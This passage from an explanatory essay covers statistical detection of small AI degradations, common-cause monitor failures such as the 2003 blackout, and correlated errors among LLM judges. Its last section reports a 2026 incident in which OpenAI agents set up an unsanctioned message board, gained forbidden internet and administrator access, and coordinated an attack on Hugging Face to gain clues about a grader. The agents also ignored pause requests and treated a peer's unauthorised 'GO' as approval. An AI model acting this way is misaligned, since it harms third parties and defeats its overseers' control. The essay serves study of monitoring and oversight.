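where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, a three-point drop takes only about 2,900 trials per version, while a half-point drop takes about 101,000.

Engineers can detect a drop with fewer questions if they give both versions the same ones. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend counting only the questions that exactly one version answers correctly. If the two versions are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. The required number of questions is then roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / (drop)², where p is the share of questions on which the versions differ. If p is 10 percent, detecting a one-point drop takes about 7,800 questions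 instead of 25,600.

Kübler and colleagues tested this method on 25,282 questions. Running the same model again, or on different hardware, changed the score on 1.3 to 2.8 percent of the questions, because rounding depends on the order of the calculations. The method correctly treated these changes as noise. It also flagged a 0.79-point drop in a compressed version of Llama 3.1, even though that version had improved slightly on one of the benchmarks.

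When Kübler and colleagues pooled all the questions into one test, the smallest drop it flagged was about 0.3 points, in a larger model. This is close to the limit of what the pooled test can detect, since it would miss a true drop of exactly 0.3 points about a third of the time. Two other tests, which first examine each benchmark separately, flagged a version whose overall score had fallen by only 0.11 points. The method works only if the fault is present during the test. A benchmark run on correctly configured servers would have found nothing wrong with Sonnet 4 in August 2025, however many questions it contained.

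### Faults that fall on a few

Averages are even less informative when the harm is concentrated. Suppose 0.1 percent of a company's agents fail every task and the rest still succeed 80 percent of the time. The overall success rate falls only to 79.92 percent, and detecting that drop takes about 3.9 million trials per version.

The company could instead inspect agents one by one. If it picks 1,000 at random from a large population, the probability that it picks none of the broken ones is

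(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If one in 1,000 agents is broken, a random audit of 1,000 agents has a 37 percent chance of including no broken ones. Auditing 3,000 agents lowers that chance to 5 percent. If inspectors recognise a broken agent only half the time, an audit of 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of finding none.

The audit still takes far fewer trials than watching the average. An agent that normally succeeds 80 percent of the time would fail seven tasks in a row in only about one of every 78,000 audits, so seven tasks are enough to identify an agent that always fails. Giving seven tasks to each of 3,000 agents takes 21,000 trials, while watching the average takes millions. The advantage shrinks if a broken agent fails only on rare tasks that the audit doesn't include.

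Ordinary software has the same problem. Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* explains that some changes slow its project-tracking software only for a few very large customers or for those with an unusual configuration. Measurements that combine hundreds of customers can hide these slowdowns, which accumulate if nobody fixes them.

### Adding up small pieces of evidence

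A monitor on a running system gets new results all the time, so it doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of trials. A sequential test updates its verdict after each result. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It keeps a score that can't fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + evidence from the latest task).

For a drop in the success rate from 80 to 79 percent, each failure adds ln(0.21/0.20) ≈ 0.0488 to the score, because failures are slightly more likely after the drop. Each success changes it by ln(0.79/0.80) ≈ −0.0126. At 80 percent, the average change is about −0.0003 per task, and the score stays near zero most of the time. At 79 percent, it is about +0.0003, so the score climbs until it crosses a threshold, h, and triggers an alarm. The score cannot fall below zero, which keeps a long healthy period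 from pushing it so low that a later decline would take longer to detect.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If D is the size of the average change per task, here about 0.0003, then approximately

tasks between false alarms = (e^h − h − 1) / D,

tasks from the drop to the alarm = (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / D.

The first quantity grows exponentially with h, while the second grows only in proportion to it. The table gives the average delay for three sizes of drop, with the scoring adjusted for each size.

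| Success rate falls from 80% to | One false alarm per 100,000 tasks | Per million tasks | Per 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 8,400 tasks | 15,400 | 22,800 |
| 75% | 750 | 1,060 | 1,380 |
| 70% | 240 | 330 | 410 |

With the CUSUM test, making false alarms a hundred times rarer makes the detection delay less than three times as long. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts how he showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms.

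These figures assume a constant normal success rate of 80 percent. If the rate is instead 79.5 percent, perhaps because users have started bringing slightly harder tasks, the detector designed to give one false alarm per million tasks gives one about every 54,000.

Experiments suggest that unstable baselines are common. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes monitors that tracked the internal activity of a small language model during training. In all three tests, the monitors raised false alarms on a healthy run, even with thresholds 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, but the differences between healthy runs were larger than the noise within any one of them.

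*KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to look for growing unfairness in models that predict disease, in 48 runs across three random seeds. At the middle of three thresholds, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed detections came from another. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no standard threshold. A hospital would have to weigh the clinical harm from late detection against the work of reviewing false alarms.

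*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes one remedy for networks of agents, a CUSUM whose threshold changes continuously to keep the rate of false alarms at a chosen level. But a threshold that adapts to recent data can also adapt to a slow decline, and then the alarm stops just as it would if the agents had recovered. Comparing against a fixed reference, such as last year's results on the same tasks, avoids this problem.

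### Catching small faults in practice

Meta routinely detects much smaller changes than these, though in a quantity that is easier to measure. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for software changes that waste computing power across millions of servers, and can detect an increase of 0.005 percent in a service's processor use.

FBDetect measures each small part of a program separately, because relying on a larger sample alone could take weeks to years even at Meta. If a part accounts for 0.1 percent of processor use, a rise of 0.005 percent of the total is a 5 percent rise for that part, which is much easier to see. The system then applies CUSUM and another statistical method to find possible changes. In Meta's environment, 99.7 percent of the changes flagged by such methods alone would be false positives, mostly from passing events such as server failures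 and maintenance, so further steps remove changes that soon disappear or follow a daily pattern. A separate procedure looks for gradual trends. In its most sensitive setting, FBDetect needs hours of new data.

Meta also tests software before release. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these tests can find slowdowns as small as 0.01 percent.

AI developers can borrow some of these techniques, but they have nothing like a processor's time counter for measuring answer quality. Somebody has to judge whether each answer is right, and those judgements are noisy.

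A canary release limits the damage a faulty version can do while the developer tests it. The developer gives the new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and withdraws the version if its results are worse. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day and sends 1 percent of them to the new version. The developer can measure the old success rate almost exactly from the other 990,000 tasks, so about 13,000 tasks on the new version are enough to detect a one-point drop. Collecting them takes 32 hours. At the same 1 percent share, a service with 10,000 tasks a day would need over four months.

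Anthropic used canary groups in 2025, but the three bugs still reached its users. A canary can show only the effects a change has during the trial, and a different change made the routing error much worse 24 days after it began. In 2026, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before wider release.

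Outsiders can monitor a model as well. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The checks found 37 suspected changes. Checking one service hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for services that don't reveal probabilities. It looks for prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can alter how often it gives each one.

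Both methods detect whether a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse. They would also have missed the Claude Code problems of 2026, because the underlying model service had not changed.

### When a small fault matters

A degradation too small to measure usually doesn't matter to a single user, but the harm can add up across many users. In the 25,600 trials needed to detect a one-point drop, the worse version fails about 256 extra times. A drop of 0.1 points takes about 2.5 million trials to detect and causes about 2,500 extra failures by then. The smaller the drop, the more failures accumulate before anyone can be confident that it is real. Spread over 2.5 million tasks, 2,500 clumsy sentences hardly matter, but 2,500 wrong drug doses matter a great deal.

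Small faults also add up. On one of Meta's platforms, about a tenth of the roughly 800 slowdowns found each year increase processor use by only 0.005 to 0.01 percent. Yoon and colleagues estimate that together these would have wasted around 4,000 servers.

Errors can also accumulate within a single task. If an agent needs 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, 99 percent reliability per step gives a success rate of 37 percent, and 98 percent reliability gives 13 percent. Testing each version on about 50 tasks is enough to detect that drop. A fault that accumulates within a task therefore tends to become easier to detect as it becomes more harmful, provided that someone checks the finished work. Agents that correct their own mistakes would have a smaller drop in success rate, which would be harder to detect.

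Concentrated harm is more likely to stay hidden, unless the few who suffer it complain. In both of Anthropic's episodes, people noticed that their work was going badly and said so, and the company had channels for hearing them. But an agent that receives bad output from another agent may use it without reporting a problem. A company that runs such a network could have each agent record when it rejects or redoes another agent's work, and compare those records across the network. This would follow Huang and colleagues' advice to combine observations from many components, since each one sees only part of the system.

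## Monitors that fail together with what they watch

Combining observations from many components only helps if the observers don't all miss the same thing. Suppose a house has two smoke alarms, and each fails to go off in one fire out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, both alarms will stay silent in one fire out of 10,000. But if both run on mains power, neither will go off when a fire starts in the fuse box and cuts the power. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for one shared reason, so a spare doesn't help. It is particularly bad because the fire that the alarms are meant to detect also disables them.

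A blackout on 14 August 2003 left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. It began in Ohio, where a utility's alarm software had stopped working and no one in the control room knew.

### An afternoon without alarms

The utility FirstEnergy relied on a program that alerted its operators whenever a power line failed or a voltage left its normal range. According to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm came at 14:14. The program then got stuck while processing an alarm and produced no more. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data, so the operators could have found failed lines by checking their screens one by one, but they had no reason to do so. FirstEnergy had not set up the system to warn them if the alarm program failed.

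Unprocessed data piled up, and at 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. Its software moved automatically to a backup server, as intended, but the alarm program was still stuck after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A second server protects against hardware failure, but this fault was in the software.

Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's IT staff. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw from its diagnostics that every expected process was running, and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the operators had not told them that anything was wrong.

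| Time | On the grid | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP, a neighbouring utility, touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP calls at 14:32, but the operators have seen nothing |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and fails | No alarm |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again, and an operator replies that he has no alarm and sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and fails | Callers report voltage spikes, which the operators think come from someone else's system |
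| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good | At 15:42, an operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05 | Another major line fails from overload, and the blackout begins to spread | |

The detection lag for the alarm failure was therefore 88 minutes, leaving 24 minutes before the failure at 16:05. The Task Force's simulations suggest that FirstEnergy could have prevented that later failure by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. The operators might not have done this with working alarms, since they had no formal training for such an emergency and didn't cut anyone off even after 15:42.

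Another organisation, the Midwest ISO (MISO), was supposed to watch over the region's grid. Around midday, one of its analysts switched off the automatic runs of a program that checks the grid's condition to correct a data error. He fixed the error but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. The program was not fully back in service until 16:04. This had nothing to do with FirstEnergy's software, so two monitors can also be down at the same time by coincidence.

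NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the body that set reliability standards for the grid, blames the decisions of people and organisations, such as FirstEnergy's failure to keep trees away from its lines. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. This is fair, since the silent alarms only hid the damage, and the first major line failed while carrying just 44 percent of its rated load.

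### A bug that waited for an emergency

The software's maker, GE Energy, took about eight weeks to find the bug. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) explains that it was a race condition. Two processes could write to the same data within milliseconds of each other, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

GE said its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, this supports a failure rate below about one per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the software, so even at that upper limit there could be nearly one failure a year among them.

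An alarm's average reliability over ordinary hours is also misleading. GE traced the failure to an unusual combination of events and alarm conditions on the grid. Such combinations are presumably more common when the grid is in trouble, which would make the program most likely to fail when operators most needed it.

### What a shared cause does to redundancy

The beta-factor model estimates how much a shared cause weakens a pair of safety devices. It assumes that a fraction β of all failures affects both devices at once and that the rest are independent.

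As before, a single device with hidden failures at a rate λ and a test every T hours has an average probability of failure on demand of λT/2. For two independent devices tested at the same time, the probability that both have failed at time t after a test is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. Adding the shared failures gives

probability that both fail on demand = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2.

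If each device has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested yearly, λT is 0.00876. If the devices are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.000026. If β is 0.1, the first term is 0.000021 and the second is 0.00044, so the total is about 0.00046, or 18 times higher. The second term makes up most of the total even though nine out of ten failures are still independent.

| Number of devices | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
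|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Two | 0.000026 | 0.000069 | 0.00046 |
| Three | 0.00000017 | 0.000044 | 0.00044 |

The last row assumes that a shared cause disables all three devices. At β = 0.1, adding the third device makes almost no difference, but lowering β to 0.01 makes a pair nearly seven times safer. Testing the two devices in a pair six months apart, and checking both whenever one has failed, also halves the time a shared failure stays hidden and lowers the probability for a pair from 0.00046 to about 0.00023.

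β is hard to know. FirstEnergy's two servers ran the same program, and the second inherited the first one's stuck state, so for this bug β was effectively 1. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI agents without evidence that their failures are independent. Researchers have looked for such evidence in programs written by different people and in models made by different companies.

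### Programs written separately

Identical copies of a program share every bug. One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and take the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version of an example defence program from the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests.

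The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if they failed independently. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

Programmers who work separately can still make related mistakes, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one in a million. But they fail together on one in 100 of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times as often.

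Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work, and described it as a test of one aspect of the method, statistical independence. They had limited their original conclusion to the particular problem they studied, and had not concluded that several versions are no better than one. They recommended using the method with care and including dependent errors in any reliability estimate.

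Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* why experiments can't establish that two versions of a program fail independently in the most critical systems. To show directly that both versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Multiplying the versions' separate failure rates would be much faster, but it assumes the independence the engineers want to prove.

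AI has made it easier to produce extra versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers, and found that combining versions improved reliability on average. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that voting among three agent-written versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, which is a useful improvement. But if each version ran a million tests, as in 1986, voting would have left an average of fewer than one failure had the versions failed independently.

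*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which twelve models attempted 224 programming problems in five languages and often failed on the same inputs. Voting brought less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one. Using different models reduced shared failures more than using different programming languages did, and rewording the prompt had almost no effect.

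### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

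Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A model's brand also does not always reveal its origins. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

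Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Plain agreement would exaggerate this trend. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measure

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

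which is 0 for models that agree only as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes into account how probable each model considers each answer.

They then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41. A model used as a monitor would tend to approve the mistakes it would make itself.

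Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each matched the reference answer 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

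A standard formula converts the correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number for these three judges is about 1.4. Adding more similar judges could never raise it above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

Mistakes in the reference answers could account for part of this correlation, because good judges would agree with each other and disagree with a wrong reference. If 3 percent of the references were wrong, two judges that each matched 92 percent of them would show a correlation of about 0.3 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that altering up to 10 percent of the references hardly changed the correlation. However, they report this test for weaker judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that wrong references matter less.

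The same caution applies to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and unanimous verdicts were right only 91 percent of the time. But a verdict counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves.

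Voting can also suppress a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent. An alarm that needs a majority could suppress a correct warning in the same way. An alarm that goes off whenever any model objects would let the warning through, but it would also raise many false ones.

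### Too many alarms, and clues in different places

People who receive many false or trivial alarms tend to stop taking them seriously, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agents once a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy ones. Staff then receive about 100 false alarms a day. If one real fault appears each month, only about one alarm in 3,000 is real. A second monitor with the same error rate nearly doubles the work if it wrongly flags different agents. Since the same few people read all the alarms, their fatigue makes them more likely to miss a real alarm from any of the monitors.

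The blackout shows that operators can miss an alarm even when it works. MISO's system registered that circuit breakers on FirstEnergy's lines had opened, but its operators missed the alarms. To interpret an alarm, they had to look up which line the breaker belonged to, and some lines required a second look-up. They didn't learn of the first major line failure until they reviewed the breaker log that evening. An alarm that takes several steps to interpret is easy to put off when others are waiting, though the Task Force does not attribute the missed alarms to fatigue.

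FirstEnergy's staff had most of the evidence between them. The IT staff knew that both servers had failed, and would have known that this stopped the alarms. The operators knew that outsiders kept reporting problems their screens didn't show. The operators rarely shared what they heard, even with one another. Some worked across the hall from the others. They kept separate handwritten logs and had no systematic briefing at shift changes. One log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, although the operator may have written it later.

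Evidence of a fault in AI systems can be split between companies as well as between rooms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts. It points out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the mistake happened earlier, in a search or a task passed to another agent, and that a different company may control the logs. This is expert judgement rather than a measurement of how often it happens, but it describes the same gap as at FirstEnergy, except that contracts and privacy rules separate people from the evidence instead of a hallway.

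### Making silence an alarm

Operators are used to reacting to signals, so a missing signal is easy to overlook. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens stayed at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no indication that anyone noticed the flat lines. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute told The Register that people should be suspicious of a system that is "behaving abnormally well".

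If the monitor sends a heartbeat, a separate device can do this task instead of people by raising an alarm when the signal stops. But the heartbeat must depend on the function that matters. At Microsoft's cloud service, virtual machines with broken network connections kept sending heartbeats by another route. At FirstEnergy, the diagnostics after the restart showed every process running, so a heartbeat that only confirmed this would not have revealed the frozen alarm program either.

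A better heartbeat would test the whole path to the operators' screens. Once a minute, a separate program could report a simulated line failure and check that the alarm appeared there. If two missed tests in a row had triggered a warning, FirstEnergy's operators would have known about the problem by about 14:17, some 48 minutes before the first major line failed. The warning would have to bypass the alarm program and go to the operators themselves, since FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to the IT staff. The equivalent test for an AI monitor is to send it a known bad output every few minutes and check that a person receives the alert.

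Frequent tests of this kind reveal a monitor that has stopped, but not one that runs normally and can't detect a certain type of fault, because that monitor passes every test that uses a familiar fault.

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to see how a system responds. GE used it to find the alarm bug. Its engineers fed alarms to the program and added delays to the code, which gave the two processes more time to collide. They eventually reproduced the crash, which three million hours of normal use had not triggered.

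This is good evidence that fault injection can expose rare timing bugs, but the engineers already knew a bug existed and roughly where to look. GE's Mike Unum doubted more testing would have revealed it before the blackout. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, took the opposite view of such failures in general and blamed developers for ignoring research on how to build robust software.

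Pan and colleagues recommend similar tests for AI agents, using faults such as crashes, missing messages, wrong values and corrupted memory. They cite experiments in which disrupting an agent's web connections showed that its reliability depended on the surrounding software as well as the model.

Testers can also use planted faults to measure how much two monitors' misses overlap. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of the faults in a test. If their misses are independent, about 10 out of 1,000 faults will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, like the errors of the three judges above, about 60 will. A thousand planted faults are enough to tell these cases apart, so testers can check the independence assumption for monitors of ordinary reliability, though not at the levels of reliability that Butler and Finelli had in mind. The result holds only for the kinds of fault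 the testers thought to plant.

### Monitors that work differently

Choosing a monitor from another company is a weak form of diversity. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was compared to. Combining models helped most when their errors differed most, which happened when a model that often withheld a verdict was paired with one that usually gave one. The study compared only six combinations, so these findings are tentative.

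Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak models were much more independent. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) averaged 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

By a rough calculation from their figures, two leading models that are each wrong 8 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, are both wrong in about 4.8 percent of cases. Replacing one of them with a small model that is wrong 34 percent of the time lowers this to about 3.6 percent. But the mixed pair disagrees in 35 percent of cases, compared with 6.5 percent for the similar pair, so people would have to settle about five times as many disputes. The extra work may be worthwhile for a few dangerous actions, but hardly for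 every message in a large network.

A monitor that isn't a language model can differ more from the system it watches. A pressure gauge on a hospital's oxygen tank will reveal a missed delivery whatever went wrong in the scheduling software. Pan and colleagues propose blocking clearly prohibited actions with fixed rules, enforced by a program that the agent cannot change. A spending limit, for instance, doesn't depend on how a model interprets an invoice. Such rules only cover dangers that someone foresaw, and people who misunderstand a task can write the same misunderstanding into both the agent's instructions and the rules. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly points out that the models in a group all judge a program against a specification they didn't write and can't question.

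### Observers outside the system

FirstEnergy's system kept sending accurate data to AEP and MISO throughout the afternoon, so both could see some of what FirstEnergy's own operators could not. AEP noticed the trouble on the shared line within minutes and called three times, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their silent alarms over AEP's calls. After the second call, a technician at AEP's substation confirmed the fault, but AEP decided to treat some of its own readings as a "fluke" and investigate further.

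A tree-trimming crew saw the second major line touch a tree at 15:32, but FirstEnergy didn't receive the report until 15:45, and it identified the wrong line. The operator could see power still flowing on the line named in the report, which added to the confusion.

Outside observers eventually shortened the detection lag. The operator contacted the IT staff at 15:42 partly because people kept calling about failures that his computer didn't show. The calls might have exposed the problem an hour earlier if FirstEnergy had required its operators to check the breakers directly whenever an outside report contradicted their screens. A company running a network of agents could adopt the same rule for complaints from customers and other companies. It could also let someone outside the team that runs the agents pause them while staff investigate.

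## The unsanctioned message board among OpenAI's agents in 2026

An alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to a group of AI agents that were leaving each other messages in a place OpenAI had not meant them to use for communication. On 27 June 2026, the staff decided to let the agents continue. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took another nine days to discover that its own agents were involved.

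The message board is probably the closest documented case of an unintended process growing inside a network of AI systems. It began with one note on 12 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop it came 68 days later. Several groups of people saw parts of it before then.

### A note in a software store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that are meant to keep most agents apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. The agents need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and downloads new ones. Many agents used the same copy of Artifactory with the same login. This shared access was a latent condition in James Reason's sense, because one supposedly isolated agent could write something there that another could read.

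According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first stored a file of its own there on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a security flaw. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

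Unlike a self-replicating prompt, these notes could reach other agents without being copied, because agents that got stuck found them while searching for a way to continue.

| Date | Days since first note | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | About 14 | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in July |
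| 27 June | 46 | An alert about scanning of the internal network led staff to the agents and their board | Staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | 54 | Artifactory had crashed, and staff found that agents had administrator access | OpenAI took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it |
| 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
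| 19 July | 68 | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the agents within six hours |
| 20 July | 69 | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

The staff who investigated the June alert worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for handling the crash did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

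### The board comes back

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it late on 4 July. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on 6 July. The rebuild also cleared the message board, but only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

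One of them was ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of test software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, less than three days after the rebuild, agents set up a new board through a feature the repair had left open.

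The agents that restored the board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Deleting the messages did not change the model's weights, so whatever the model had learned about finding such channels was still there. Thompson's compiler posed a similar problem, since cleaning the visible files did not change the program that would write the next ones. But agents could also come up with the idea on their own. The agent that started the most popular board didn't know about another board that had opened hours earlier. After hours on a task it judged impossible, it noticed that it could leave messages and asked for ideas.

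That detail and the best figures on scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The main board had 53 agents after three hours and 76 after six. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

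The agents that used the board were mostly stuck. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy some private data. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about this grader. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions, but agrees that many agents kept going because of the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not check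 this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The scoring also gave the agents no reason to stop. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark for admitting defeat as for being caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune article.

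### How agents took up each other's goals

Agents that found the board soon received requests from other agents, and many treated these as work to do. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while that agent was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. When METR picked 30 agents at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to that agent. Because the sample was so small, the true share of agents that received one could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent.

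The coordinator had some agents look for others that were running out of computing budget and persuade them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, but whose results would help the rest. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover real companies. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the message as authorisation and went ahead.

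Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. They generally recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought the results would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. Agents also interfered with each other and ignored requests to pause.

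In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, a belief spread poorly when each newly convinced agent had to convince the next. The message board avoided this problem because hundreds of agents could read the same message directly. It also needed no attacker, since the shared goal came from the agents' own tasks rather than from researchers who wrote or evolved the ideas, as in the experiments.

### What happened during training

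After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of earlier attempts by its models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). In one of the training runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that counted all unauthorised messages together would have shown nothing unusual.

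Attempts to probe computer systems outside the assigned task also became more common during a training run. The training method, reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and some of these attempts earned one. OpenAI's goblins had spread in a similar way, but people noticed those without a special search.

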